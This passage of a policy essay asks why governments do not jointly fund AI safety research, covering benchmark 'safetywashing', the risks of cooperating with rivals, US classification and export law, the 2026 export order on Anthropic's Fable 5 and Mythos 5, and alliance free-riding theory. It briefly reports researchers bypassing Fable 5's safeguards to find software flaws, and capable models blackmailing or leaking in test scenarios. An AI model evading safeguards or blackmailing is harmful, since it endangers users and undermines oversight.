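| Avoids common misconceptions | TruthfulQA | 81.2% |
| Gives answers that people prefer | MT-Bench | 78.7% |
| Shows little bias in decisions about people | Discrim-Eval | 33.2% |
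| Resists human-written attempts to get round its safeguards | Human Jailbreaks | −31.4% |
| Does not just repeat the user's opinion | Sycophancy | −66.8% |
| Lacks knowledge useful for chemical weapons | WMDP, chemical | −81.1% |
| Lacks knowledge useful for cyberattacks | WMDP, cyber | −86.0% |
| Lacks knowledge useful for biological weapons | WMDP, biological | −87.5% |

Ren and colleagues concluded that scores on around half of the safety benchmarks they examined correlated closely with general capability and the computing power used in training. A company could therefore build a larger model and advertise its higher scores as progress on safety, a practice they called "safetywashing".

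These figures support the security explanation only indirectly. They show that capable models do well on many safety tests, but a government wary of pooling would want to know whether safety research produces capable models. The two are connected because a researcher trying to raise a score like QuALITY's will probably do it by making the model better at reading. Ren and colleagues thought this had already happened in scalable oversight, the study of how people can supervise systems whose work they cannot fully check. They considered many of its methods to be general capability improvements labeled as oversight. They also suspected that some researchers describe capability work as safety work to win grants. An international fund would attract such applications too, and a government could end up paying for a partner's capability research.

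Research at the bottom of the table has the fewest side effects on capability, but it deals with the most sensitive subjects. A developer cannot improve a WMDP score by making a model smarter, since smarter models know more about weapons. The developer has to remove that knowledge or block access to it. A fund that avoided all research closely tied to capability would be left with a good deal of work on weapons.

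Later studies confirmed that the relationship varies but made the individual figures look less reliable. *Safety, or Just Capability?* (Wang, Han and colleagues, 2026) tested up to 22 models from 2024 and 2025 on four safety benchmarks for AI agents. In one, R-Judge, a model reads records of what an agent did and decides whether each was safe. When Wang and colleagues gave equal credit for spotting harmful and harmless records, R-Judge scores had a 71% correlation with scores on MMLU, a common test of knowledge. When they counted only harmless records, the correlation was 16%. It had been 85% on that second measure with their first nine models, so the choice of models mattered as much as the choice of measure.

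Ren and colleagues found something similar for calibration, which is how well a model's confidence matches its accuracy. In chat models, one common measure of calibration had a 95.5% correlation with accuracy, and another had a correlation of only 20.1%. The estimate that half of all safety benchmarks measure capability therefore depends partly on which scoring methods their designers chose.

There is more evidence that capability can make models less safe. In Wang and colleagues' study, models with more knowledge did worse at avoiding blackmail and leaks in fictional scenarios. *Taxonomy and Consistency Analysis of Safety Benchmarks for AI Agents* (2026) reports preliminary signs from several benchmarks that more capable agents are easier to attack or more likely to misbehave on their own. *How Should AI Safety Benchmarks Benchmark Safety?* (2026) argues that a safety benchmark might reasonably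 rate GPT-5 below GPT-2, a far weaker model from 2019, because only GPT-5 could help design a weapon. If capable models need more protection, governments have more reason to fund safety research that does more than make models smarter.

### The risks of cooperating with a rival

Bucknall and colleagues approached the problem from the side of governments. In April 2025 they asked which areas of technical safety research geopolitical rivals, such as the United States and China, could work on together, and identified four risks:

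- The research could advance AI capabilities in general, including harmful ones. A country that wanted to be the only one to benefit would object to this.
- It could help a rival more than it helps the leading country, through its results or through the knowledge and resources that partners share along the way.
- It could expose sensitive information about other strategic technologies, such as the defences of a power grid.
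- It could give a partner the opportunity to do harm, for instance by planting a backdoor, a hidden way into a shared system.

They then judged how serious each risk was in four areas: verification (described above), protocols, infrastructure and evaluations. Protocols are agreed procedures and good practices, such as a common definition of an AI incident or thresholds for unacceptable risk. Infrastructure covers the computers and software that researchers use. Evaluations are tests of what models can do and how safe they are.

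| Area | Advances capabilities in general | Helps a rival in particular | Exposes sensitive information | Gives a partner the chance to do harm |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Verification | Minimal | Minimal | Minimal to moderate | Minimal to moderate |
| Protocols | Minimal | Minimal | Minimal | Minimal |
| Infrastructure | Minimal to moderate | Minimal to moderate | Moderate | Moderate |
| Evaluations | Minimal to moderate | Minimal to moderate | Moderate | Minimal to moderate |

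Protocols are the easiest area for cooperation because the partners mostly write down what they all know already. They don't have to reveal new techniques or give foreigners access to their models, and they can leave out topics that involve national security. Countries have long done this in cryptography, where they agree on international standards but build and protect their own systems. The main danger is political, since states and companies sometimes use standards to favour their own industries.

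Verification is relatively easy because the partners can decide beforehand what to check. Bucknall and colleagues compare it to the Open Skies Treaty, under which countries let one another fly over their territory with certified sensors of a fixed resolution. If the arrangement works, the observers learn little beyond what everyone has agreed to share.

Infrastructure is riskier because it has so many uses. A computing cluster that can run large safety experiments can also train a dangerous model, and partners who connect it to their existing systems may have to explain how those systems work. But a country would be more likely to get caught misusing a shared cluster than its own. Software for running tests is less risky to share than computing power, and the UK and Singapore have made theirs available to others. The risk rating for evaluations is mainly due to the biological, chemical and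 cyber tests.

The table contains no rating above "moderate", even though the partners are rivals. On this assessment, no whole area of research is too dangerous to share. But the ratings are the researchers' own judgements, and they did not claim to have settled which areas are most suitable. They also did not rate interpretability or training methods such as RLHF, which may carry the greatest risk of advancing capabilities.

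The area with the highest risk ratings includes a shared research cluster, one of the projects on which governments could save the most by pooling money. A cluster would be expensive, and Bucknall and colleagues compare its potential economies of scale with those of CERN, the European particle physics laboratory, and the International Space Station. Protocols hardly need a common fund, because governments can write them with little more than staff time and travel. Verification may be the best compromise, because some of it requires costly work on hardware and the risks are still fairly low.

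The risks should be smaller between allies. A government may not mind if an ally's AI industry benefits from joint work, and it has less reason to expect sabotage. The American and British institutes jointly tested OpenAI's o1 model before its release in 2024, which required far more trust than writing a protocol. Some risk remains, because each additional partner could leak secrets and companies in allied countries still compete. If allies publish a result that makes all AI more capable, rivals will also be able to use it. But if the risks are only moderate between the United States and China, they cannot easily explain why Canada and the United Kingdom do not share a budget for the less sensitive work.

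### Research that is already public

Companies and universities publish a great deal of safety research, including much of the work in the hard cases above. The survey by Barez and colleagues has contributors from Anthropic and from universities in several countries, and they released code that anyone can use to reproduce key findings. Bucknall and colleagues report that since 2017, Americans working on AI safety have had more co-authors in China than in any other foreign country, although most of their papers have no foreign co-author. If individual researchers can share this much across the deepest rivalry in the field, the difficulty of separating safety research from capabilities and secrets cannot be a reason for governments to share nothing.

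A defender of the security explanation could reply that the published work is a biased sample, because researchers choose what to publish and some remove anything that might help to build stronger models. *Evaluating Superhuman Models with Consistency Checks* (2023), for example, states that its authors deliberately removed all ideas about capabilities. Companies may hold back more, and outsiders cannot tell how much. This is a fair point about research that stays private, but these removals also suggest that people who know the work well can often separate the sensitive part from the rest, which the premise says is difficult.

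Governments might also become stricter. Bucknall and colleagues note that safeguards which seem sufficient while a technology is not considered sensitive may no longer be enough once its security risks become clear, citing early nuclear research as an example. A ministry that expects this to happen with AI might avoid joining a shared programme it would later have to leave. Classification and export controls can already restrict some joint work. Yet rivalry has not always prevented sharing, even in the nuclear field, where the United States gave the Soviet Union basic designs for devices that prevent unauthorised detonation.

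Neither reply explains why governments do not jointly fund research that its authors will publish in full anyway. A government reveals no more by paying a tenth of the cost of a public paper than by paying all of it. There must therefore be another reason why governments do not pool money for open research, such as wanting to support local universities.

The premise still applies to a substantial part of the field, most clearly to realistic tests for biological, chemical and cyber capabilities, unpublished techniques for drawing out a model's full abilities, and studies that require access to unreleased models or to the weak points of a country's infrastructure. It also applies to shared computing power unless the partners can monitor how everyone uses it. It is less clear whether it applies to new methods for training or understanding models, because nobody can reliably predict which will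 make AI more capable. It hardly applies to protocols, tests for ordinary faults such as bias, or verification tools that partners can build in the open.

Some projects have both shareable and sensitive parts. Bengio and colleagues, for instance, call for shared filters to keep weapons-related material out of the data on which developers train their models. Governments could pay for the software together without much risk. The list of what to filter out is more sensitive, because a reader would learn from it which information is worth looking for.

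## How classification and export controls limit joint research

The third premise of the security explanation is that governments value control of the research more than the savings from pooling. Their secrecy rules and export laws are evidence of this, because governments apply them even though they make joint work slower and more expensive.

Suppose the American, British and Canadian governments jointly pay for a study of whether an unreleased AI model could help someone break into a power grid. The team includes a British engineer in London and an Indian doctoral student at an American university. American officials contribute a list of the grid's weak points, and an American company provides the model. All three countries have security rules, but the American ones matter most here because the list and the model both come from the United States.

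### Classified information

Under Executive Order 13526, which President Obama signed in 2009, American officials classify information as Confidential, Secret or Top Secret, depending on how much its release could damage national security. They can classify information about weaknesses in infrastructure, so a list of such weaknesses would almost certainly qualify. They may not classify basic research that has no clear connection to national security.

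To see the list, a person needs a security clearance, a signed secrecy agreement and a "need to know", which means that their work requires that information. A clearance requires an investigation of the person's finances, foreign contacts and past, which often takes months. The Indian student would have almost no chance of getting one, since the United States normally clears only its own citizens. The British engineer could rely on a British clearance, because the two governments have agreed to protect each other's secrets, but American officials would first have to approve the release of the list to Britain. If they had marked it NOFORN, which bars all foreign nationals, the engineer could not see it even with the highest British clearance.

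The need-to-know rule also restricts people who have clearances. Scientists often find mistakes by showing their work to colleagues who were not involved in it, but on a classified project those colleagues usually have no need to know.

Under originator control, the agency or government that produced information decides who else may have it. If the British engineer used the American list to discover a new way into the grid, Britain would need American permission to tell Canada, even though Canada had paid for part of the study. A report that combines material from several governments generally has to follow the strictest restriction on any of it. This is a nuisance with three partners, but in a fund with ten members, any one could hold up a result that the other nine wanted to use.

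Officials would also review the team's paper before publication and could remove details or block it. Other researchers could not check a finding based on data they were not allowed to see. Young scientists, who need publications to find jobs, would have a good reason to work on something else.

The rules for information about nuclear weapon design are even stricter. Under the US Atomic Energy Act, it is secret as soon as somebody produces it, even if no official has classified it. The original 1946 act ended the wartime exchange of nuclear research with Britain.

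### Testing AI for nuclear risks

The US Department of Energy began testing Anthropic's Claude models under these rules in 2024. Staff of its National Nuclear Security Administration, which maintains the country's nuclear weapons, tried to get the models to reveal dangerous information in a Top Secret computing environment. Anthropic could not have done this alone, because judging whether an answer would help someone build a bomb requires knowledge that most of its employees are not allowed to have.

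In August 2025, Anthropic and the agency announced a classifier, a small AI system that distinguishes worrying conversations about nuclear weapons from harmless ones about nuclear energy, medicine or policy. They divided the work so that most of it needed no secrets. The agency drew up a list of warning signs that it could share with Anthropic, which used the list to write artificial conversations and build the classifier. In preliminary tests, the classifier sorted about 96% of them correctly. Anthropic began using it on real conversations with Claude and planned to share the approach with other developers through the Frontier Model Forum. A common fund could have paid for Anthropic's half of the project, but it could hardly have paid for the agency's half, because most of the fund's members would not have been allowed to know what that work involved.

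In November 2024 the American institute had set up a wider group for such work, the TRAINS Taskforce (Testing Risks of AI for National Security). It had experts from the defence, energy, homeland security and health departments, and no foreign members. When the institute became CAISI in 2025, the Commerce Department told it to keep working with the defence, energy and homeland security departments and with the intelligence agencies.

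Cooperation between American companies and agencies has since grown. In *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026), Anthropic promised American officials expanded early access to its most capable models, and technical staff and computing power for their tests. It did not name the Energy Department among the agencies it had been working with, so the current state of the nuclear tests is unclear.

### Export controls and foreign researchers

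Export controls apply to privately held knowledge as well as government secrets. The Commerce Department's Export Administration Regulations cover goods, software and "technology", which roughly means the information needed to develop, produce or use a controlled product. Under the deemed export rule, sharing such technology with a foreign national inside the United States can count as exporting it to that person's home country, as Harvard Law Review's *Is Access to Fable an Export?* explains. The rule does not apply to permanent residents. British and EU export laws have no such general rule and mostly deal with technology that crosses a border.

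For the power grid study, the American university would have to find out whether export controls covered any unpublished technology in the project and, if so, whether sharing it with Indian citizens required a licence. If it did, the student would have to wait for one or work on something else. Violations can lead to prison. In 2009, an American court sentenced John Reece Roth, a plasma physicist at the University of Tennessee, to four years, partly for giving graduate students from China and Iran access to technical data from an Air Force drone project. Prosecutors brought that case under the separate rules for military technology, but a university lawyer would remember it when a professor proposed a joint project on AI and cyberattacks.

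Shared software can cause the same problem. Greenberg Traurig's *AI Company Anthropic Suspends Access to Claude Fable 5, Claude Mythos 5*, a law firm's guide for companies, warns that controls on a model may extend to internal tools, AI agents and any other system that sends prompts to it. If several governments connected a shared testing platform to a controlled model, they might have to check the nationality of every user of the platform.

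### The exemption for fundamental research

Most university research avoids these rules because of a policy from the Cold War. In the early 1980s, American officials worried that the Soviet Union was learning from the country's open laboratories. In 1985, President Reagan issued National Security Decision Directive 189 (NSDD-189), which directed the government to leave the products of fundamental research unrestricted "to the maximum extent possible" and to use classification if it needed to keep some of them secret. The directive defines fundamental research as basic and applied research whose results scientists ordinarily publish and share broadly. The Bush administration reaffirmed the policy in November 2001, after the September 11 attacks.

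The export regulations contain a similar exemption. An American university can therefore work with foreign partners on a benchmark for bias or a study of how a published model works without a licence, as long as the team intends to publish the results. American secrecy law does not explain why governments have no common fund for this kind of research.

However, the exemption covers what researchers produce, not everything they use. If a company lends a team the unpublished weights of a new model, the weights may still be subject to export controls even if the team publishes all its findings.

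Researchers can also lose the exemption by accepting national security restrictions on publication. A sponsor may check a draft for its own trade secrets, but a project loses the exemption if its sponsor has a general veto over publication. Cautious governments might join a common fund only if they could withhold dangerous results, but granting them that right could bring otherwise open research under export control.

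NSDD-189 is only a presidential policy. Officials can still classify a line of research, Congress can restrict it by law, and a president can replace the directive.

The power grid study could take three forms, depending on how much sensitive material the partners wanted to use:

| | Open study | Study with controlled technology | Classified study |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who may join? | Anyone the partners choose | Foreign researchers too, but some need a licence | People with clearances from approved countries |
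| What data can they use? | Published or invented examples of grids | Company information that the licences cover | Real weak points, for those with a need to know |
| Which model can they test? | One that is already public | An unreleased one, if the company and the licences allow it | An unreleased one on a secure government system |
| Who decides on publication? | The researchers | Mainly the company that owns the technology | Every government whose secrets are involved |

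The open study would be easy to pool money for, but it would reveal the least about the actual danger.

### The export order of June 2026

Until 2026, the American government applied its AI export controls almost entirely to computer chips. The Biden administration had also written a rule on model weights, but the Trump administration rescinded it in 2025, saying it burdened American companies.

In April 2026, Anthropic announced Mythos, a model so good at hacking that the company withheld it from the public and gave access to selected organisations so that they could repair their software first. According to The Star's *Inside the British lab hunting for dangers lurking in AI* (2026), the UK's AI Security Institute was the only government organisation outside the United States to receive the model for safety testing, and it released its findings six days after the announcement. The EU negotiated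 for weeks before Anthropic offered it access in early June.

On 9 June, Anthropic released two versions of a newer model. Fable 5 had strong safeguards and was open to the public, while Mythos 5 had fewer and went to a few partners who defend computer systems. The British institute had tested both before release.

Three days later, Anthropic received a letter from the commerce secretary, Howard Lutnick. News Times' *Lutnick's letter to Anthropic warned of curbs on top AI models* (2026) quotes it as requiring a licence to supply either model "to any destination worldwide or to any 'foreign person' wherever located". The order applied to Anthropic's foreign employees and to allied governments, including their AI institutes. Anthropic had no reliable way to check its users' nationality, so it switched off both models for everyone.

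Lutnick cited an unacceptable risk that military intelligence services in China, Russia or other countries of concern would use the models, according to iTnews' *US saw risk of Anthropic models being diverted to foreign military intelligence*. He gave Anthropic no details. The immediate cause was a report by Amazon researchers, who had bypassed some of Fable 5's safeguards and got the model to identify software flaws.

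The government and Anthropic disagreed about how serious this was, and *A Kill Switch for Frontier AI* (Rozenshtein, 2026) sets out both accounts. David Sacks, Trump's former AI adviser, said that the technique could make a cyber weapon work and that Anthropic had refused to fix the problem or withdraw the model. Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026) describes the flaws as minor and already known. The company later tested the Amazon technique on other models and found that several weaker ones, including the Chinese model Kimi K2.7, could identify the same flaws. If Anthropic was right, the order kept allies from using Fable 5 without denying China the ability that had caused the alarm.

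On 26 June, Lutnick relaxed the order to let Anthropic supply Mythos 5 to a list of trusted organisations, including their foreign employees, and to let Anthropic's own foreign staff use it again. The list had more than 100 companies and institutions, according to South China Morning Post's *US eases ban on AI model Mythos feared to aid cyberattacks* (2026). All of them were American, as Chatham House's *The US government’s latest U-turn on Anthropic’s Mythos sends mixed signals* (2026) points out. A British engineer at a listed American company could therefore use the model before the British government's testers.

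The Commerce Department lifted the remaining controls on 30 June, and Anthropic restored public access to Fable 5 the next day. By then the company had trained a new filter that blocked the Amazon technique in more than 99% of cases. The British institute was testing Mythos 5 by 25 July, according to iTnews' *Anthropic's Mythos 5 targeted real developers in UK cyber test*.

The US government kept some control over access after the order ended. In July, CNBC reported that the administration was deciding which organisations could use the most sensitive models from Anthropic and OpenAI. Constantin (2026) notes in *The White House is now deciding who gets access* that the White House called the arrangement voluntary and that CNBC's sources disagreed.

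### Whether using a hosted model is an export

Lawyers questioned whether Lutnick had the power to issue the order. When someone in London uses Fable 5, the model stays on the company's servers and only its answers go to London. Rozenshtein, a law professor, thinks a model's weights would be the easiest part to control under export law, because they are the technology itself. But ordinary users never receive them.

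Lutnick relied on two legal provisions, according to the law firm Mayer Brown's *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026). One allows the government to impose interim controls on emerging technologies essential to national security. The other allows the Commerce Department to tell a company that it needs a licence because its product might reach military intelligence services in certain countries. The department has often sent similar letters about chips for China. Just Security's *Legal Considerations Related to the Anthropic “Export Controls Directive”* found nothing new in the method but called the order's breadth unprecedented because it applied to every foreign national in the world.

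The government's past practice was a problem for Lutnick. In advisory opinions from 2009, 2011 and 2014, the Commerce Department had told companies that letting foreigners use software over the internet was not an export, provided they did not receive the underlying technology or source code. In January 2026, the House of Representatives passed the Remote Access Security Act, which would extend export controls to remote use. House members evidently thought the department did not yet have this power.

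The Harvard Law Review essay compares a hosted model to object code, the form of a program that a computer runs. The deemed-export rule does not cover object code, even though an engineer can sometimes reconstruct the programmer's source code from it. Someone who types questions into Fable 5 receives even less of the technology.

The government's best reply is that if foreigners can copy much of a model's ability through its answers, the difference between using a model and receiving its technology matters less. In this kind of copying, called distillation, a developer asks a strong model a huge number of questions and uses the answers to train its own model. Anthropic has itself complained that Chinese companies such as DeepSeek do this.

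Rozenshtein suggests the government could also argue that a model's instructions for a cyberattack are controlled technology. That would justify controlling dangerous answers, but to justify banning all foreign use, the government would have to show that Anthropic's filters were too weak to stop such answers, which was the point in dispute.

No court settled the question. Legion LegalTech, an Anthropic customer with employees in Canada, sued on 23 June but dropped the case after access returned (Spencer Fane, *Diana Lyn Curtis Shutzer Comments on AI Export Controls in Law360*, 2026). Members of Congress had also asked whether the department had consulted other agencies as required. Jeffrey Kessler, the official in charge of export controls, told a House committee in July that there had been no interagency review and that the law did not require one (S&P Global, 2026).

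If export law covers only weights and other technical information, a foreign partner can test a hosted American model without a licence. But if it covers any use of the model, the government can require a licence from every foreign tester, even for a harmless study of how well the model handles Swahili. While the law remains unclear, a cautious university may keep foreign colleagues from using the newest American models.

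### Britain's response in June

The British government reportedly spent the weekend after the order asking the White House for an exemption. The Next Web's *Britain lobbied Trump for an exemption from the Anthropic AI ban* says that Washington replied that there was "zero chance". On 16 June, a minister told the House of Lords that Britain was in touch with the American government but declined to comment on its export decisions. The debate, which Westminster Brief's *Artificial Intelligence* (2026) reproduces, soon turned to how Britain could depend less on American companies.

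The minister pointed to £1.6 billion of investment in British AI, made up of £500 million for AI companies and £1.1 billion for a hardware plan. Lord Tarassenko, an adviser to the Alan Turing Institute, wanted the government to pay for a British model too, and thought the institute could train one for millions of pounds. Nobody in the debate proposed a research fund with other countries that had lost access. Most speakers treated the order as a reason to build more in Britain.

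### The White House request in September

In September, Anthropic released Mythos 5.1 without first giving it to the British institute to test. British officials worried about a "wider protectionist shift" among American technology companies, according to IT Pro's *Anthropic reportedly withholds access to Mythos 5.1 from UK safety testing body*. But the institute had tested OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra days earlier, so Anthropic's decision may have applied only to Mythos 5.1.

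On 24 September, Politico reported that the White House had asked Anthropic and OpenAI not to share new models with the UK AI Security Institute until American agencies had tested them. The request came from the Office of the National Cyber Director, which advises the president on cybersecurity, and a British official confirmed it the next day, according to Stan (2026), in *White House wants US review before UK AI Security Institute tests*. On 22 September, Anthropic had released Claude Opus 5.5, and OpenAI had released GPT-6 Sol and GPT-6 Luna.

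A senior American official said the aim was to secure American systems before partners received the models. There is some logic to this, because a model that can find unknown flaws in software is most dangerous before the software's owners have repaired them, and each additional group of testers is another possible source of leaks. The official also gave a simpler reason, "Because they're American companies", and said the government had followed this policy with every new frontier model. If so, the policy had not prevented the British institute from testing Mythos in April, Fable 5 in June or GPT-6 Astra in September.

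This was a request, not a licensing rule, so the companies could in theory have refused, but after June they knew how the government might respond. Anthropic appears to have complied. It said Mythos 5.1 was available only to American organisations for the time being and that it was working with the government to add international partners.

Some commentators blamed Britain. Preston Byrne, an American lawyer, suggested that the country might get earlier access to American software if it regulated online speech less heavily. Others blamed the voluntary testing system. The Next Web's *Anthropic skipped UK pre-release tests for Mythos 5.1, the FT reports* quotes the campaigner Ed Newton-Rex, who said that an institute which relies on companies to volunteer their models "has no teeth". But a British law requiring testing would not remove the problem, because a company could then face contradictory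 instructions from the British and American governments.

### The reported reversal in October

On 11 October, the Telegraph reported that the Trump administration had dropped the request and that the institute could again test unreleased models from Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind. The newspaper credited private lobbying by the British AI minister, Kanishka Narayan (Butcher, *UK to call for AI security as White House reverses ban*, 2026). Representatives of Trump, OpenAI and Anthropic did not immediately respond to questions from Reuters (The Straits Times, *US reverses course on Britain’s testing of AI models*, 2026).

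The two governments still disagreed about regulation. Trump favoured self-regulation, while Narayan was preparing to say in a speech the next day that AI companies could not be left to regulate themselves and needed better security. The prime minister, Andy Burnham, had promised to use Britain's G20 presidency in 2027 to seek common international safety standards.

Geoffrey Irving, a former chief scientist of the British institute, told the Guardian that the AI companies' own security would not prevent a hostile country from stealing their models. If he is right, keeping out testers from a close ally does little to protect those models, because an enemy could steal them directly from the developers.

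### How far the events support the premise

The American decisions of 2026 are good evidence that the leading AI power puts control ahead of cooperation, even with one of its closest allies. American officials were willing to delay British testing or go without it, although it cost American taxpayers nothing and Bloomberg has described the UK institute as the best-funded government-backed AI body in the world. The United States may well make the same choice about joint funding if the only benefit is a lower research bill.

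However, Washington did not give up very much to keep control. In September, the White House asked that American agencies test first and did not rule out British tests later. The June order was much more drastic, but it lasted only 18 days, and Lutnick issued it in a hurry without consulting other agencies. These decisions do not show whether Washington would accept a permanent loss to keep control.

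Hostility towards Anthropic may also have contributed. Earlier in the year, the Pentagon had declared the company a supply-chain risk after a dispute over how the armed forces could use its models. Rozenshtein reports that the government had no plans to impose the same controls on other models with similar abilities. But hostility towards Anthropic cannot be the whole explanation, because officials also asked OpenAI to limit the release of GPT-5.6 in June and to withhold its new models from Britain in September.

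A more serious limitation is that both disputes were about access to models. No government in either dispute withdrew money from a joint programme or refused to pay into one. A state could guard its newest models and still contribute to a fund for research that does not need them.

One country's preference for controlling access to models can also discourage others from funding joint research. Before the Canadian government paid for a joint programme to test frontier models, it would want to know whether its researchers could rely on having access to them. In June, American officials ended all foreign access to two Anthropic models within hours, and a joint fund would have had no more protection than the company's other customers. Canada might therefore decline to contribute even if it had no secrets to protect and no wish to control the research. Researchers at the University of Surrey recommend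 that governments negotiate guarantees of access with one another instead of relying on commercial contracts.

The events of 2026 offer little evidence that governments outside the United States prefer control, though the premise claims that governments in general do. Britain and the EU both wanted more access to American models, and Britain lobbied for it. Britain did not have to share any comparable models of its own in return, so it is unclear how willing it would have been to share them in the United States' position.

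## Free-riding and burden-sharing as the rival explanation

A preference for secrecy explains little about why governments with few secrets to protect, such as those of Canada, Kenya and Singapore, have not started a joint fund. Free-riding is an easier explanation, because it can keep a fund empty even if all the governments trust one another.

Economists worked out this argument in the 1960s to explain who paid a much larger bill, the cost of defending Western Europe.

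### The economic theory of alliances

In 1964 the United States spent 9% of its national product on defence, while Luxembourg, its smallest ally in the comparison, spent 1.7%. Many Americans concluded that the smaller members of NATO were irresponsible. *An Economic Theory of Alliances* (Olson and Zeckhauser, 1966) argued that the same pattern would appear if every ally followed its own interest.

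An army that deters an attack on one ally also deters an attack on its neighbours, so each ally benefits from what the others spend. Olson and Zeckhauser imagined two countries, Big Atlantis and Little Atlantis, that pay the same price for each unit of defence, though Big Atlantis values each unit more. On its own, each country would keep buying until one more unit was worth only as much as it cost. Once they are allies, Big Atlantis's army protects Little Atlantis too. That army is already larger than the one Little Atlantis would have bought for itself, so Little Atlantis buys nothing, and Big Atlantis buys as much as it would have alone.

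A small ally usually spends something on defense. Free protection saves it money, and it may put part of the saving into its own forces. But the large ally's share of the cost is still bigger than its share of the benefit.

The alliance also ends up with too little defence. Its members would do best to keep expanding their forces until

MRS₁ + MRS₂ + … + MRSₙ = MC

The marginal rate of substitution (MRS) is the amount of money a member would give up for one more unit of defence, and the marginal cost (MC) is the price of that unit. The left side adds up the benefits to all members. A government acting alone counts only its own benefit, so it buys less defence.

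Bargaining does not help the large ally much. It could threaten to cut its forces, but the small ally knows that the large ally would lose more from the cuts. Olson and Zeckhauser therefore expected American appeals to fairness to cause quarrels without bringing in much money.

To test the theory, they ranked 14 NATO members by the size of their economies and by the percentage of national product they spent on defence. The correlation between the two rankings was 0.49, where 0 means no relationship and 1 means identical rankings. Data for 1960 gave 0.635. The relationship remained after they allowed for income per person, so higher incomes in the larger members did not fully explain it. They found a similar pattern at the United Nations in 1961, where countries with larger economies were more likely to pay their assessed contributions in full or to pay extra.

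Pipelines, supply depots and other shared NATO facilities were an exception. The allies negotiated what percentage of the bill each would pay, and the smaller economies paid more relative to their income. Norway paid about seven times as much as the United States on that measure. Olson and Zeckhauser thought the percentage formula was the main reason. When a country with a 10% share agrees to spend another dollar, its partners add nine, which makes a larger budget attractive. But the facilities were all in continental Europe, where they brought in foreign currency and eventually became the property of the host countries, so the formula may explain only part of the difference.

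Later evidence from NATO is mixed. Sandler and Shimizu, in *NATO Burden Sharing 1999–2010*, found almost no sign that rich allies carried the defence burden of poor ones between 1999 and 2009, though they found some in 2010. Hillison (2009) found that large members still did more than small ones in military spending and in the aircraft they sent on missions. Whether researchers find free-riding in alliances evidently depends on the period and on what they count as a contribution, so a small country's failure to pay for AI safety does not prove that it is free-riding.

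### Benefits that a country keeps for itself

Portugal did not fit the original theory. It had the second-smallest economy of the 14 allies but the second-highest rate of defence spending, because its army was fighting an independence movement in Angola, then a Portuguese colony. The troops added to NATO's strength, but Portugal paid for them for its own purposes.

The economist Todd Sandler and others built such cases into the joint-product model, in which one defence budget can produce several kinds of benefit. Nuclear deterrence protects all the allies. An anti-missile battery mainly protects the area around it, and soldiers who put down a rebellion or rescue people after a flood help only the country that employs them. The larger the share of the benefit that stays within a country, the more its government will spend without any agreement. Hillison found that the number of troops allies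 sent on NATO missions varied with this mix of shared and national benefits.

Distrust can therefore strengthen an alliance, as Olson and Zeckhauser had already noticed. Allies that distrust one another keep larger armies. They coordinate less and waste some of the money they spend, but the alliance may still have more forces than it would if its members trusted one another.

A national AI institute also has several products. Every country can use the testing methods it publishes, but the home country gets most of the benefit when the institute's staff advise ministers or look for weaknesses in the country's hospitals and power stations. The joint-product model can therefore explain why governments fund their national institutes well but leave a common fund empty, even if nobody cares about secrecy.

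The joint-product model makes the free-riding explanation stronger but harder to distinguish from the security explanation. Some benefits, such as advice to ministers, are national by nature, while others are national because a government keeps the results secret. If most of the national benefit comes from secrecy, the model and the security explanation describe the same behaviour.

### Total effort, best shot and weakest link

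The theory of alliances assumes that contributions add up, so a battalion from Belgium and one from Italy make two battalions. Hirshleifer (1983), in *From weakest-link to best-shot*, pointed out that the level of many public goods instead depends only on the largest contribution or only on the smallest.

| Type | What determines how much everyone gets | Example | Example in AI safety |
|---|---|---|---|
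| Total effort | The sum of all contributions | Cutting greenhouse gas emissions | Testing models in many languages and subjects |
| Best shot | The largest single contribution | Discovering a polio vaccine | Discovering a better way to control AI agents |
| Weakest link | The smallest contribution | Eradicating smallpox | Making sure that no developer skips basic precautions |

Hirshleifer showed that free-riding does the most damage to best-shot goods. If another country will make the discovery anyway, a smaller effort adds nothing, so only the leader has a reason to contribute. Free-riding does the least damage to weakest-link goods, because a country that cuts its own contribution also cuts what it receives. Harrison and Hirshleifer, in *An Experimental Evaluation of Weakest-Link/Best-Shot Models of Public Goods*, tested all three types on volunteers who took turns contributing, and the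 results strongly confirmed this order.

The economist Scott Barrett is more hopeful about best-shot goods. In a chapter of the International Task Force on Global Public Goods' *Cross-Cutting Issues* (2006), he notes that a single country may gain enough from a discovery to pay for all of it. An American charity funded both of the main polio vaccines for the benefit of Americans, and the whole world now uses them. But this works only if somebody rich enough has the problem. Companies and governments have put far less money into vaccines for tropical diseases, which mostly threaten poor countries. In AI, the United States has a strong reason to study how models might help someone attack American banks, but much less reason to find out whether they give dangerous medical advice in Swahili.

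Governments free-rode on smallpox eradication even though the benefits were enormous and secrecy was not an obstacle. According to Barrett, the programme needed about $100 million in international aid over roughly ten years and has saved the world about $1.35 billion a year. The United States alone gained about $150 million a year, mainly because it could stop vaccinating. Yet governments gave so little voluntarily that the programme nearly failed. They could easily neglect AI safety research too, because its benefits are much harder to measure.

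### Which type AI safety research belongs to

Blomquist and colleagues find all three types in AI safety. They classify shared assessment standards as total-effort problems, and fundamental advances in formal verification or robustness (a system's ability to handle unusual or hostile inputs) as best-shot problems. They classify basic safety capabilities and monitoring as weakest-link problems, because unsafe development in one country can harm people everywhere.

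The research seems to be mostly a mixture of total effort and best shot. Evaluators in Seoul and Nairobi can test models in different languages, and their results add up. But only one team needs to develop a new training method, such as reinforcement learning from human feedback, for others to use it. So a small country's government has reason to wait for the leaders' discoveries but less reason to wait for tests that concern its own population.

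The weakest-link problem arises when people use the results of safety research, since even a perfect method for preventing accidents does little good if one careless developer ignores it. A leading country therefore has a selfish reason to share its basic safety methods, even with rivals, and perhaps to pay for others to adopt them, because the harm from an accident in a rival's laboratory could spread across borders. The security explanation works best for research where this danger seems small compared with the advantage of keeping the results secret.

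Free-riding also depends on how easily a project divides into smaller parts. Barrett thinks it would probably not have been worthwhile for any single country to build the CERN laboratory or the ITER fusion reactor. Governments that wanted one had to find partners, and half a reactor would have been useless. Most AI safety research consists of projects that one institute or university can afford, so a government can always fund a little by itself and never has to choose between pooling its money and going without. A large shared computing cluster would be an exception, and free-riding should be less of an obstacle there.

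### An illustration with three states

A hypothetical example shows how free-riding and secrecy would each keep a common fund from working. Three states benefit from safety research, and all of them can use the total amount, G. One unit of research costs one unit of money. The first state values the research at 60 ln G, the second at 30 ln G and the third at 10 ln G, where ln is the natural logarithm. One more unit is worth about 60/G to the first state, 30/G to the second and 10/G to the third, so its value falls as the total grows.

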